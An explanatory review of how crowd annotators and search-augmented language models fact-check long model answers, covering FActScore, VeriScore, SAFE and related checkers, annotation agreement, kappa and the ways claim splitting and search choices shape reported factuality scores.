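# Crowd annotators and search-augmented language models as fact-checkers of long answers

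## What it means to fact-check a long answer

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often answer a question with several paragraphs, which can contain dozens of factual statements, some right and some wrong. To judge an answer's accuracy, researchers split it into short statements, look for evidence on each one and count how many the evidence supports. Both paid workers and language models connected to a search engine have done this job. Showing that the models do it better than the workers requires defining a correct verdict and choosing how to score a checker, and both choices affect the result.

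### From an answer to its claims

Biographies make a convenient test because most of what they contain is a matter of record. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FACTSCORE*, asked three commercial models for short biographies and had people compare them with English Wikipedia. One biography, of the television performer Ylona Garcia, had a sentence crediting her with appearances in three shows. Split up and checked, that sentence looks like this:

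| Statement | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Garcia has been in various TV shows | Supported |
| She was in *ASAP* | Supported |
| The name *ASAP* is short for All-Star Sunday Afternoon Party | Supported |
| *ASAP* is a television show | Supported |
| She was in *Wansapanataym Presents: Annika PINTAsera* | Not supported |
| That programme is a television show | Irrelevant |
| She was in *Maalaala Mo Kaya* | Not supported |
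| That programme is a television show | Irrelevant |

The second statement about each of the two unconfirmed shows counts as irrelevant because it matters only if Garcia appeared in that show. Neither "true" nor "false" fits the sentence as a whole, and it is only one of many sentences to check. The models' biographies averaged between 111 and 155 words and contained 26 to 41 such statements each. In ChatGPT's biographies, 40% of sentences mixed supported and unsupported information.

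Earlier researchers judged larger units of text. Some gave partly right text its own label, and others failed any text that contained an error. Min and colleagues reject both methods because judges disagree about what "partial" means and because the strict rule gives the same score, zero, to a biography with two thirds of its statements right and to one with a tenth right.

Min and colleagues split an answer into claims, which they call atomic facts. Each is a short statement carrying one piece of information. *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (2024) lists four properties that a claim should have: it cannot be divided further without losing meaning, it keeps the sense of the original, evidence can show whether it is true, and a reader can judge it without the surrounding text. Claims cut from real prose often lack one of these properties. For example, Min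 and colleagues tell annotators that if a sentence says Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry while at the Sorbonne, the claim that she was at the Sorbonne should pass only if she was there when she won.

Some sentences cannot be split into smaller claims without losing part of their meaning. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) gives the example of a claim that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 karate championship solidified his reputation. A checker can confirm the victory and the reputation without learning whether the victory solidified the reputation. *VERISCORE* also excludes opinions, advice and fiction from its count, since no evidence could settle them.

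### Factual precision and its assumptions

Factual precision is the share of an answer's claims that the evidence base supports. The evidence base is the set of sources a checker may consult, which for Min and colleagues was English Wikipedia. Write $y$ for an answer, $A_y$ for the list of claims in it and $C$ for the evidence base. Then

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[\,C \text{ supports } a\,]$$

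and the score of a model $M$ over a set of prompts $x$ is

$$\text{Factual precision}(M) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[f(M_x) \mid M \text{ answers } x\big].$$

The indicator is 1 when the evidence base supports the claim and 0 otherwise, so $f(y)$ is the number of supported claims divided by the number of all claims. The model's score is the average of $f$ over the prompts that it answered. The Garcia sentence, taken alone, scores 4 out of 8. Irrelevant claims stay in the denominator. The published figures for ChatGPT are 50.0% supported, 27.5% not supported, 8.3% irrelevant and 14.2% for prompts that it declined. Dividing 50.0 by the 85.8 that remains without the declined prompts gives the reported score of 58.3%, which shows that irrelevant claims are counted.

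Because declined prompts aren't scored, a model can raise its score by refusing to write about people it knows little about. It can also avoid errors by writing less. Lage and Ostermann (2025), who rebuilt the method with openly available models in *OpenFActScore*, note that it measures precision but not recall, the coverage of what an answer should have contained. Min and colleagues describe a biography of Mary I of England that has high factual precision but never explains how she returned to the line of succession and became queen.

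The definition also depends on three assumptions stated by Min and colleagues: nobody can dispute whether the evidence base supports a claim, every claim weighs the same, and the sources do not conflict or overlap. They chose biographies and Wikipedia because the assumptions hold reasonably well there.

Even in biographies, people can disagree about whether a source supports a claim. The title of Wikipedia's article on Gerhard Fischer calls him an inventor, but the metal detector he is known for existed decades before his patent, so the claim that he was an inventor can reasonably be labeled either way. Min and colleagues attributed about 70% of the disagreements between their annotators to cases like this.

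Giving every claim equal weight suits a biography better than an answer to a question. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, collected model answers to questions about misleading information on Japanese social media. Asked whether an ambulance is free in Japan, one model replied that a call normally costs money, which is false, and that the number to dial is 119, which is true. Counting those two claims equally gives a factual precision of 50%, although the person who asked got the wrong answer. Only 25.2% of the 1,913 claims answered the question directly. All six language models they tested as checkers did worse on these direct answers than on the supplementary claims, by 3.6 to 12.4 percentage points, though the gap was statistically significant for only three of them.

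Sources can conflict even within Wikipedia. Tim Fischer became Australia's ambassador to the Holy See in 2009 according to the text of his page, but in 2008 according to a table on the same page. The open web has more room for such conflicts, but Song and colleagues rarely found them. In 7 of 320 claims, some search results supported a part of the claim that others contradicted. Change over time may be a larger problem. Niwa and colleagues judged that the answers to 46% of their questions could change, so they attach a date to every verdict.

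### Supported, contradicted, inconclusive

A claim is supported if the evidence base backs it, even if the claim is false. *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (2025) defines a set of sentences as supporting a claim if, supposing the sentences were true, they would give a reader more reason to believe it. The sentences themselves may be wrong. For example, Wikipedia's text on the film producer Sajid Nadiadwala said the film *Kick* won him various awards for a debut director, but a table correctly showed one. A model that copied the text would make a supported but false claim.

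Song and colleagues divide claims that lack support into two groups. A claim is contradicted if at least one search result contradicts some part of it. It is inconclusive if the search results neither support nor contradict some part of it, or both support and contradict the same part. Read literally, these definitions overlap when the evidence conflicts. *ElementCheck* (2026) removes the overlap by reserving "refute" for claims where no search result supports the contradicted part, and labels claims with conflicting evidence "not enough evidence".

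Annotators working for Song and colleagues applied the labels to 320 claims, marking 176 (55%) as supported, 9 (2.8%) as contradicted and 135 (42.2%) as inconclusive. Because so few claims were contradicted, Song and colleagues merged the last two labels into "unsupported" for the rest of their work. Min and colleagues had used a merged label from the start, "Not-supported", for both claims that Wikipedia contradicts and claims that it doesn't address.

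Merging contradicted claims with those the search results neither support nor contradict makes 45% of the claims in Song and colleagues' sample look like errors, although the search results contradicted only 2.8%. Counting only the contradicted claims would undercount errors, since hardly anyone publishes a page to deny an invented detail. One biography in Min and colleagues' study listed *Cleopatra* (1934) among Julia Faye's notable films. The Wikipedia pages for Faye and the film do not mention each other, and the researchers class this as a contradiction. A claim's absence from a full, well-kept page is some evidence against it, but its absence from a short page about an obscure person is very weak evidence.

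How inconclusive claims are counted can make the same model look mediocre or nearly perfect. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had OpenAI's gpt-5-mini write encyclopedia articles from memory and compared their claims with Wikipedia wherever the subject had an entry. On average, Wikipedia supported 68.4% of the claims and refuted 1.2%, while 30.5% were unverifiable. Under the 2023 formula, the model scores about 68%. Saeed and Razniewski also define a precision that excludes unverifiable claims, dividing the number of supported claims by the number that were either supported or refuted. Applied to the average shares, it gives about 98%.

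Refutations are sometimes more common. The evidence supported 48.6% of Niwa and colleagues' claims, refuted 13.1% and left 29.2% open, while the remaining 9.1% were opinions and other uncheckable statements. The higher refutation rate is unsurprising because their questions came from circulating misinformation and many of their answers came from older models, but a single label for refuted and open claims would have hidden it.

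### The checkers and the need for verdicts in bulk

A crowd annotator is a paid worker hired through a platform such as Upwork or Prolific and not chosen for knowledge of the subject. A domain expert has research or professional training in the subject of the claim. An automated checker is a language model pipeline that splits an answer into claims, retrieves evidence for each and gives a verdict. One example is the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE), introduced in 2024, which gets its evidence from Google Search.

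Developers turned to automation because human checking is slow and expensive. Min and colleagues paid about $4 for each biography, and they estimate that checking the 6,500 biographies they later scored by machine would have cost $26,000 by hand. Niwa and colleagues, who had three professional annotators judge every claim independently, spent about $7.50 a claim. At $4 an article, checking the roughly 1.3 million articles that Saeed and Razniewski generated would cost more than $5 million, even if each were checked only once. A developer who compares versions of a model needs new verdicts for each version. If the verdicts are also used to train a model which answers to prefer, new ones are needed throughout training.

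### Scoring a checker

The simplest way to compare two checkers is to give them the same claims and count how often their verdicts match. That share is their agreement. It can be high for uninteresting reasons: two checkers who each say "supported" 95% of the time, at random, will agree on 90.5% of claims. Kappa corrects for this. With $p_o$ for the observed agreement and $p_e$ for the agreement that chance alone would produce, given how often each checker uses each label,

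$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Values from 0.61 to 0.80 count as "substantial" on a widely used scale, though its cut-offs are a convention.

To find out which checker is right, a researcher needs reference labels, the verdicts that a study treats as correct. A checker's accuracy is the share of its verdicts that match the reference labels. Its precision for the "supported" verdict is the share of the claims it marked "supported" that have that reference label. Its recall is the share of the claims with that reference label that it marked "supported". This precision is different from factual precision, which measures an answer rather than a checker.

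Take 100 invented claims, of which the reference labels mark 60 as supported and 40 as not supported, and two checkers, A and B.

| Verdict of A | Verdict of B | Claims | Reference: supported | Reference: not supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | Supported | 70 | 45 | 25 |
| Supported | Not supported | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Not supported | Supported | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Not supported | Not supported | 20 | 10 | 10 |

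A says "supported" 80 times and B 70 times, so chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. The five figures follow:

| Measure | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Kappa | (0.90 − 0.62) / 0.38 = 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Accuracy | (50 + 10) / 100 = 60% | (45 + 15) / 100 = 60% |
| Precision | 50 / 80 = 62.5% | 45 / 70 = 64.3% |
| Recall | 50 / 60 = 83.3% | 45 / 60 = 75% |

A and B agree on 90 of 100 claims, with a kappa that most readers would find reassuring, but each is wrong on 40. Someone who passed every claim without reading it would be just as accurate. A and B share 35 errors, having both wrongly passed 25 claims and wrongly rejected 10. Adjudication, which means deciding afterwards which of two conflicting verdicts is right, would miss these shared errors if it covered only the ten claims on which A and B differ. Each checker is right on five of those ten.

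Shared errors are a practical worry because checkers often see the same evidence. In Song and colleagues' study, three annotators who read the same search results gave the same verdict on 82% of 50 claims, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.73. This agreement shows that people interpret a given set of snippets alike, but not whether a better search would have changed the verdict.

Reference labels can also be wrong. Niwa and colleagues let a verdict of "supported" or "refuted" outrank "not enough information", so if one annotator found a relevant page and two found nothing, the one annotator's verdict became the label. This is sensible because finding a page is more informative than failing to find one, but it also means that one person's misreading can determine the label.

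A checker can be poor on single claims and still estimate a model's overall score well, if its errors cancel. Human annotators put the factual precision of ChatGPT's biographies at 58.3%. One automated checker that Min and colleagues built, with ChatGPT giving the verdicts, estimated 65.1%. Another, which combined a small LLaMA model with a second statistical test, estimated 58.7%. But the ChatGPT version was better at spotting unsupported claims, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 80.2 out of 100, against 70.5 for the LLaMA version. Most of ChatGPT's mistakes were accepting unsupported claims, which raised its estimate. Errors that cancel do little harm when a developer only wants to rank models, but they matter when each verdict decides which sentence to correct.

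## How paid annotators check an answer

The 58.3% score for ChatGPT's biographies is based on the verdicts of freelancers whom Min and colleagues hired through Upwork. Researchers later judged automated checkers against the same verdicts, so any weakness in how the freelancers reached them also weakens claims about the checkers.

### From 183 names to a set of labels

Min and colleagues chose 183 people with Wikipedia pages from Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia. They sorted the candidates into 20 categories by five levels of fame and four regions of the world, and sampled evenly across them. They measured fame by how often a person occurs in Wikipedia or how many views the person's page gets, whichever was larger. Even sampling gives obscure people far more weight than they would have in most users' questions.

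Each of three models then received the request "Tell me a bio of" followed by a name. InstructGPT and ChatGPT answered without a search engine, while PerplexityAI used one. Simple rules filtered out the refusals.

A first group of annotators divided the biographies into claims. To save them time, the researchers had InstructGPT draft the list of claims to check, which the annotators then corrected. They split the model's claims further in 18% of cases and merged them in 34%, so the draft more often divided the text too finely than too coarsely.

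A second group of workers checked the claims. Each task showed three biographies of the same person, one from each model, alongside Wikipedia. The first page displayed was a guess at the most relevant one, and workers were told to follow links and search the rest of the encyclopedia. They marked each claim Supported, Not-supported or Irrelevant. For each Supported claim, they also had to select the Wikipedia sentence that backed it, or the section or article title if no single sentence was enough. They rewrote any sentence that contained a failed claim. They could not use other sources or their own knowledge.

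The instructions also covered awkward cases. Elizabeth Taylor and Richard Burton divorced but later married each other again, so the claim that they divorced counts as unsupported unless a later sentence mentions the second marriage. If a biography wrongly calls *Always* Brad Johnson's first film, the correct detail that Steven Spielberg directed it is labeled Irrelevant. A claim that someone has a friendly personality counts as unsupported unless Wikipedia contains something similar.

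Annotators earned $15 to $25 an hour and spent about 25 minutes on a task. When all three models answered, the three biographies contained about 102 claims on average, which left roughly 15 seconds per claim, including the search and any rewriting. One Wikipedia sentence can settle several claims at once, which eases the pace, but annotators still didn't have time for a long search on each doubtful detail.

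Two workers labelled the same biographies in 10% of the tasks, and a single worker labelled the rest. The pairs agreed on 96% of claims from InstructGPT, 90% from ChatGPT and 88% from PerplexityAI. Min and colleagues do not report kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. If both workers used the three labels at the rates found in the whole data set, the kappas would be about 0.93, 0.82 and 0.73. The gap between the models is wider in kappa than in raw agreement because most of PerplexityAI's claims were supported, so workers would agree on them more often by chance.

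PerplexityAI probably had the lowest agreement because it often copied text from search results, including opinions and passages about the wrong subject. About a quarter of its biographies contained material that was irrelevant from the start, compared with around 1% for the other two models. One answer to a question about John Estes included a sentence about the actor William Estes. The worker marked all four claims in that sentence Irrelevant without having to decide whether they were true.

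### Disagreements and mistakes

Min and colleagues sort the debatable claims, which caused about 70% of the disagreements between workers, into four kinds. In 21% of all disagreements, the claim had more than one reasonable interpretation. In 16%, the claim was very likely but Wikipedia did not state it directly. Another 11% depended on how strict the worker was. For example, one model described a building in Edmonton as the city's first with a LEED certificate, a rating for environmentally sound construction, but according to Wikipedia it was the first to reach LEED Gold. Another 21% involved subjective claims, such as that the actor Chadwick Boseman became a pioneer.

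Plain mistakes made up a further 21%. One involved the claim that the cricketer Jack Leach is a left-handed batsman. The evidence was in a table on the England team's page. Inconsistencies within Wikipedia and confusion between two people with similar names made up the remaining tenth. All these percentages are consistent with a sample of 19 disagreements, so a category of 21% may consist of only four cases.

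Workers agreed on about 91% of claims, so if mistakes accounted for a fifth of the disagreements, they would affect roughly 2% of the claims that two people checked. This figure leaves out mistakes that both workers made, as they would have if neither had opened the England team's page.

A second analysis could catch mistakes that workers shared, because the researchers reviewed the labels themselves. They checked 30 claims from PerplexityAI's biographies that workers had marked Not-supported and found that the workers were wrong on three of them (10%). With so small a sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 27%. In the published example, which resembles the Leach case, Wikipedia's page on the newspaper *Românul* names Zamfir Arbore as a staff member, but Arbore's own page does not mention that he worked there. According to Min and colleagues, workers typically made this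 kind of error because the detail was missing from the subject's page.

The sample covered only rejected claims, so it does not measure how often workers accepted claims that Wikipedia does not support. Such errors may be rarer than wrong rejections, because workers had to select a passage before accepting a claim but could reject one without proving that they had looked everywhere.

### Experts or a crowd

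Min and colleagues call their annotators experts. All had listed fact-checking as a skill on Upwork and passed a two-hour qualification test, during which the researchers gave them individual feedback. But Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, call the annotators whom SAFE sometimes outperformed "non-expert". These are the same people, because SAFE's developers evaluated it only on the 2023 biographies, as Song and colleagues point out.

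Both descriptions are defensible. The workers had experience in checking facts, but nobody chose them for their knowledge of cricket, Philippine television or Romanian newspapers, so they were crowd annotators rather than domain experts. Their lack of subject knowledge mattered less than it might seem, because the instructions forbade them from relying on what they already knew. A cricket historian who knew which hand Leach bats with would still have had to find that fact in Wikipedia. Knowing the subject could have helped only indirectly, by suggesting which page to open.

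Whether the annotators are called fact-checkers or gig workers changes what it would mean for a machine to beat them. Beating trained fact-checkers would be a considerable achievement, but beating hurried gig workers might reflect only how little time each claim received. Min and colleagues also scored their automated checkers against the workers' labels. If the workers' carelessness explains a machine's win, it also casts doubt on the 58.3% figure for ChatGPT and on how close any checker came to the truth.

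### Finding evidence and receiving it

Later studies tried two other ways of giving people evidence. *FactBench* (Fatahi Bayat, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) had its annotators search Google. The study took 40 user requests to chatbots, each on a different topic, and collected answers from four models. An automated pipeline split the 160 answers into 4,467 claims and reworded them to make sense on their own. Three fluent English speakers did the labelling, two per answer.

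The annotators first decided whether a claim was checkable and complete. "She won the best actress award" fails because it identifies neither the woman nor the award. Both annotators accepted 82.6% of the claims, but the kappa for this decision was only 0.53, even though the pipeline was meant to have removed such claims. They then searched Google and labelled a claim "factual" if they found evidence for it on the web, or "other" if the evidence refuted it or left it open. They agreed on this label 85.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.57.

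Song and colleagues entered each claim into Google and gave their annotators up to ten results, each with a title, a short extract and a link. The annotators marked each result as supporting the claim, contradicting it or neither, and then gave a verdict on the whole claim. Of 50 claims, all three annotators agreed on 82%, two agreed on 14%, and each chose a different label for the remaining 4%.

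Song and colleagues' annotators had a kappa of 0.73, higher than the Google searchers' 0.57. Raw agreement rates are comparable only when calculated between pairs of people, and any two of Song and colleagues' annotators agreed on about 87% of claims on average.

| What the annotator did | Labels | Agreement between two people | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searched English Wikipedia | 3 | 88% to 96% | about 0.73 to 0.93 (estimated) |
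| Searched Google | 2 | 85.9% | 0.57 |
| Read supplied search results | 3 | about 87% (calculated) | 0.73 |

Raw agreement is almost the same in the last two rows, and the kappas differ mainly because of the mix of claims. In the Google study, 85.9% agreement with a kappa of 0.57 implies chance agreement of about 67%, which happens when roughly four in five verdicts are the same. Song and colleagues' claims divided more evenly, so chance agreement was about 50%. The claims and labels differed between the studies, so the comparison cannot show that searching makes people disagree more. A direct test would give the same claims to both kinds of annotator.

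A rejection means different things in the two designs. An annotator given ten search results can read them all and conclude that none supports the claim. An annotator with a search engine has to think of a query, choose which pages to open and decide when to stop, so finding nothing reflects their effort as well as the evidence. Annotators who search for themselves are also less likely to make the same error, since one may find the decisive page that another misses. This lowers agreement but alerts the researcher to the problem.

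When annotators disagree, a claim's label depends on the rule for combining their verdicts. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues counted a claim as factual only if both annotators did, so when one found a source and the other did not, the claim was labeled "other". Niwa and colleagues' rule for Japanese claims, which puts a verdict based on evidence above a failure to find any, would have labeled many of these claims factual. In the Google study, annotators disagreed on about one verdict in seven, so the choice of rule could shift its reference labels by several percentage points.

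The top search result supplied to annotators supported or contradicted the claim only 35.6% of the time, and the last one only 13.3%. To see whether a longer search would have helped, Song and colleagues re-examined 15 claims that their annotators had found inconclusive. Two were too vague to check, including one about unnamed archaeologists who dug up Roman weapons near the Colosseum. Opening the full web page confirmed one claim, about the programming framework Angular, because a notice at the bottom named Google as its maintainer. For the other 12, they searched further and found only one weak contradiction, of a claim about how batteries discharge. A longer search would therefore have changed at most two of the 15 verdicts. The sample is small, but it suggests that the annotators were usually right to leave these claims open.

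People also disagree when they see the same evidence. Song and colleagues attribute the nine verdicts that were not unanimous to four causes: mistakes such as misreading a name, different readings of a word (whether "could" in the source supports "can" in the claim), claims too long and complex to check easily, and evidence that supports a claim only through an extra step of reasoning. Better search results would not prevent the first two.

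### Fatigue, first impressions and confident wording

People do worse when they have to judge whole answers. Findeis and colleagues generated pairs of long factual answers and planted errors in one answer of each pair. Three non-expert annotators then compared the answers. They called 18% of the pairs ties and picked the intended answer in 76.83% of the rest, where guessing would give 50%. If ties were decided by coin toss, they would be right on about 72% of all pairs. A reader can easily miss one wrong detail among dozens of correct ones and may then decide by the quality of the writing.

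Findeis and colleagues suggest that time limits and fatigue may explain the result, which is plausible, but they measured neither. The 2023 biography study doesn't settle the question. Its two-hour limit was almost five times the usual length of a task, so the deadline probably put little pressure on workers, but fatigue could still have affected them. Min and colleagues found that factual precision fell towards the end of the biographies for all three models, which they attributed to later details being rarer in training data and to early errors leading to further ones. A worker who searched less thoroughly by the thirtieth claim would produce the same decline. Rechecking the later claims in a different order would help separate these explanations.

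For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) recruited workers through Prolific, accepting only native English speakers with a perfect approval record. The workers read model-written news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and marked which types of error each text contained. Some texts were decoys that a model had written for a different request. Workers rated the decoy below the other text in its pair more than 97% of the time, so they were paying attention. But they also marked the decoys down for factual errors, although the instructions asked them to judge facts regardless of the request, so an accurate summary of the wrong article should have counted as accurate. Hosking and colleagues suspect that workers formed a first impression of a text and let it influence their judgement of each type of error.

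In a second experiment the three researchers changed the tone of the texts by giving the model a hidden instruction to write either with authority or with caution, as if it were unfamiliar with the topic. They checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves, to estimate how many errors there really were. The workers reported fewer factual errors than the researchers found, and the gap was larger for assertive texts and smaller for cautious ones. The workers also reported more factual errors in cautious texts than in texts with no instruction about tone, while the researchers found fewer. Cautious texts tended to be shorter and so made fewer statements that could be wrong.

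The researchers whose labels served as the standard in this experiment had predicted the effect, and they concede that their labels are not strictly unbiased. Their prediction could have made them look harder for errors in assertive texts. However, the workers' own ratings show a similar pattern. The more assertive they found a text, the fewer errors they reported, whether or not the model had received an instruction about tone.

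Hosking and colleagues' workers judged whole texts, so the effect may be weaker when people check one claim at a time. Splitting an answer into short statements removes much of its tone, and the biography workers had to select a passage in Wikipedia before they could accept a claim. But they read each biography first and saw every claim beside its original sentence, so a confident sentence could still have influenced how they settled a debatable claim or how long they searched before rejecting one.

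## How a search-augmented language model checks an answer

The freelancers who checked the 2023 biographies read each biography before judging any of it. An automated checker splits the same job into separate requests to a language model and uses a search engine between them. When the model judges a claim, its input is often only that claim and a few lines of search results, so a mistake at an early step can cause errors in every later step.

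### One claim from start to finish

The checkers differ in detail, but most follow some version of this order:

1. Split the answer into claims.
2. Rewrite each claim so that it makes sense without the surrounding text.
3. Drop claims that are irrelevant or that no evidence could settle.
4. Write a search query.
5. Read the results.
6. Search again or stop.
7. Give a verdict.

PerplexityAI's biography of the mixed martial artist Glover Teixeira gave November 25, 2023 as the date he became an American citizen. Min and colleagues list this among PerplexityAI's errors because Wikipedia dates his citizenship to November 2020.

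A model might keep the sentence as one claim or split it into two, that Teixeira became an American citizen and that he did so on November 25, 2023. Splitting it raises the sentence's factual precision from 0% to 50%, because one of the two claims is supported. If the second claim reads "He did so on November 25, 2023", the model rewrites it as "Glover Teixeira became an American citizen on November 25, 2023". The claim then passes the filter, because it concerns the person the user asked about and a source could confirm the date.

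Next the model writes a query, perhaps "Glover Teixeira American citizenship", and reads the results. If they include the Wikipedia sentence, its year conflicts with the one in the claim, and the verdict is "not supported", or "contradicted" in a checker that has such a label. If the results mention his citizenship but not the year, a lenient model could accept the claim. A stricter one would search again and, if it never found the year, reject the claim for lack of evidence. That verdict would be correct even though nothing in the results contradicted the date.

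### What the designs change

Min and colleagues built the simplest of these checkers, an estimator that skips the rewriting, filtering and web search. SAFE, Song and colleagues' VeriScore, and the VERIFY pipeline all use Google. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues used VERIFY to produce the claims their annotators labelled. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, combined Wikipedia and Google in a checker called BAFE. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, built DeepFact-Eval for long research reports written by AI agents and compared it with several earlier checkers, including FIRE.

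| Checker | Evidence | Searches per claim | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore estimator | Wikipedia passages | One retrieval, no web search | A single true-or-false question |
| SAFE | Snippets of the top three Google results | Five by default | Separate rewriting and relevance steps |
| VeriScore | Titles, snippets and links of up to ten Google results | One, with the claim as the query | Extracts only verifiable claims, in one pass |
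| VERIFY | Google snippets | Five, each refining the query | An "undecidable" verdict |
| FIRE | Web search results | As many as the model needs to be confident | Each step yields a verdict or a new query |
| BAFE | A Wikipedia page, then titles and snippets of five Google results | None or one | Web search only for claims that fail on Wikipedia |
| DeepFact-Eval | Summaries of web documents and answers to follow-up questions | Several per round, within a budget | Context from the whole report |

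### Splitting, rewriting and filtering

SAFE's instructions for splitting an answer are nearly the same as those used for the 2023 biographies, and they work less well on other kinds of text. One extracted claim, for example, was that 3.2 is a number. In an example from Song and colleagues, a remark about Longwood House, Napoleon's residence on Saint Helena, became four claims: that it is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best such museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. If no source confirmed the praise, the remark would still score two out of four.

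Three annotators compared SAFE's lists of claims with VeriScore's for 120 texts and preferred VeriScore's in 334 of 360 judgements. This probably overstates VeriScore's advantage, because Song and colleagues left out SAFE's relevance check to save time and money, and that check might have removed some of the useless claims. They also asked annotators to choose the list with the least unverifiable content, which is what VeriScore aims to produce. DeepFact-Eval checks whole sentences instead of splitting them into claims. It rejects a sentence if any part of it fails, so Teixeira's wrong date would cause it to reject the correct statement about his citizenship too.

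Claims that lose their context cause a different kind of error. Zhao and colleagues cite "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford", from a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty. The claim no longer names the film, *The Devil's Advocate*. The FActScore estimator does not rewrite such claims, since it looks for evidence on the Wikipedia page of the biography's subject. Flaherty's page would not help even if the claim named the film, because Wikipedia gives the director on the film's page.

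Before searching the web, a checker has to restore any names missing from a claim. SAFE does this with an extra request to the language model for each claim. VeriScore does it while extracting the claims. Its model works on one sentence at a time but also sees up to three sentences before it, one after it and the user's question. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues object that this window could miss a name from much earlier in the answer, so VERIFY uses the full response. Some of VeriScore's claims were too vague to check, such as one about an unidentified systematic review of sex differences in the effects of nicotine.

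The relevance check can remove claims that belong in the count. When Song and colleagues ran SAFE's extraction steps on five texts, the check discarded 11% of 211 claims (about 23), and 58% of those (about 13) were relevant. For example, one text, which answered a question about how beautiful castles looked inside at their peak, mentioned Castello Maniace in Sicily, and SAFE dropped the claim that it was built from 1232 to 1239. Most of the other discarded items were tautologies, such as "Castello Maniace is Castello Maniace", or not claims at all. A better extraction step would not have produced them.

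SAFE's developers defended the relevance check with the example of an answer about the Eiffel Tower that adds that the Nile is in Egypt. Song and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues saw nothing like this in the answers they examined, and both groups left the check out of their own checkers. But PerplexityAI's biographies did contain irrelevant claims. "Irrelevant" labels made up 14.8% of that data and count against PerplexityAI's score of 71.5%. Dropping those claims would raise the score to about 85% with the same human labels.

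VeriScore and VERIFY filter out claims that evidence could not settle. VeriScore's filter appears to work, at least roughly, since it found 2.08 verifiable claims per sentence in GPT-4's biographies and 0.03 in its short stories. VERIFY labels each piece of an answer by type and discards questions, instructions and disclaimers. It keeps statements that depend on context, such as one that the difference in memory bandwidth between two graphics cards is relatively small. To check that statement, the model needs both cards' bandwidths and some idea of what counts as small.

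### Searching and reading

VeriScore uses the claim itself as its Google search query. This works better for short claims about named people than for the longer ones in explanations. In two samples of 200, claims from biographies averaged 7 words, while claims from GPT-4's answers to requests for simple explanations averaged 12, and the longest had 25. Song and colleagues found that the longer claims were harder to verify.

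SAFE and VERIFY both search five times by default. In VERIFY, the model reads each round's snippets, assesses whether they help to check the claim and revises the query. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues report that five rounds consistently produced relevant queries. Zhao and colleagues found many duplicates among SAFE's results.

One of their examples is the true claim that the film *City of God* received four Academy Award nominations. SAFE's searches kept returning a line from the film database IMDb in which "75 wins & 50 nominations", the total for all awards, ran into the heading "Academy Awards, USA". The model took this to mean 50 Academy Award nominations and rejected the claim. BAFE's single search returned the same line along with a Wikipedia snippet that had the right number.

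Zhao and colleagues found that BAFE agreed with human annotators more often than SAFE did, and they suggest that the extra results distract the model. Their experiment cannot isolate that effect, because BAFE, unlike SAFE, also consults Wikipedia first, reads five results per search instead of three and includes page titles.

FIRE lets the model decide how many searches to run. At each step, the model gives a verdict if it is confident and otherwise writes another query. Easy claims therefore take fewer searches, but a misleading line like the one about *City of God* could make the model overconfident, so that it stops too soon.

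Snippets can also be too short to contain the evidence. SAFE rejected the claim that the Argentine actor Antonio Gasalla had appeared in numerous plays, although several paragraphs of his Wikipedia page describe his stage career. The snippets gave his date of birth, profession and a list of screen credits. Some also contained Google's notice that certain search words were missing from the page ("Missing: career plays"), which a model could mistake for evidence against the claim. BAFE deletes these notices. Zhao and colleagues chose both examples to show BAFE succeeding where SAFE fails, so they don't show how common such errors are.

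BAFE searches the web only for claims that fail the Wikipedia check. This second check can confirm correct claims that Wikipedia omits, but it can't catch false claims that the first model accepted. BAFE also rewrites claims only at the second stage, so the first model may have to judge a claim about "the film" without knowing which film.

DeepFact-Eval retrieves documents and has a model summarise them. A summary might record that Teixeira became a citizen but leave out the date, so the model writes follow-up questions about each document to recover relevant details. If the evidence is still insufficient, DeepFact-Eval plans new queries and repeats the process until its budget runs out. Huang and colleagues added the follow-up questions because scientific claims often depend on technical distinctions. Other research agents, which lacked this step, tended to accept a claim when a document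 merely discussed the same topic.

### Verdicts with little or no evidence

The FActScore estimator prompts a language model with only the retrieved passages, the claim and the question "True or False?". If the model's probabilities are available, the estimator compares the probability of "True" with that of "False". Otherwise it looks for either word in the reply.

Min and colleagues also tried the prompt without any passages, relying on the model's memory. ChatGPT then estimated the factual precision of ChatGPT's biographies at 90.1%, compared with the annotators' 58.3%. It may have accepted so many false claims because it made the same errors as the model that wrote them. For PerplexityAI's biographies, which draw on search results, its estimate was only 3.3 percentage points too high. Adding passages from Wikipedia removed most of the overestimate for ChatGPT's biographies.

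Even with the passages, a small LLaMA model's estimate was too high, at 75.4%. Min and colleagues therefore added a second test, which hides each word or part of a word in turn and measures how well another model can fill the gap using text it looks up in a collection. A claim is accepted only if it passes both tests. This brought the estimate for ChatGPT's biographies to within half a point of the human figure, but it lowered the estimate for PerplexityAI's from 71.6%, almost exactly the human figure of 71.5%, to 61.6%.

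Checkers that read snippets also often wrongly reject a claim because the search found nothing useful. On the research reports in Huang and colleagues' study, four checkers (SAFE, VeriScore, FIRE and Factcheck-GPT) accepted only 37% to 58% of the claims that the reference labels marked as supported.

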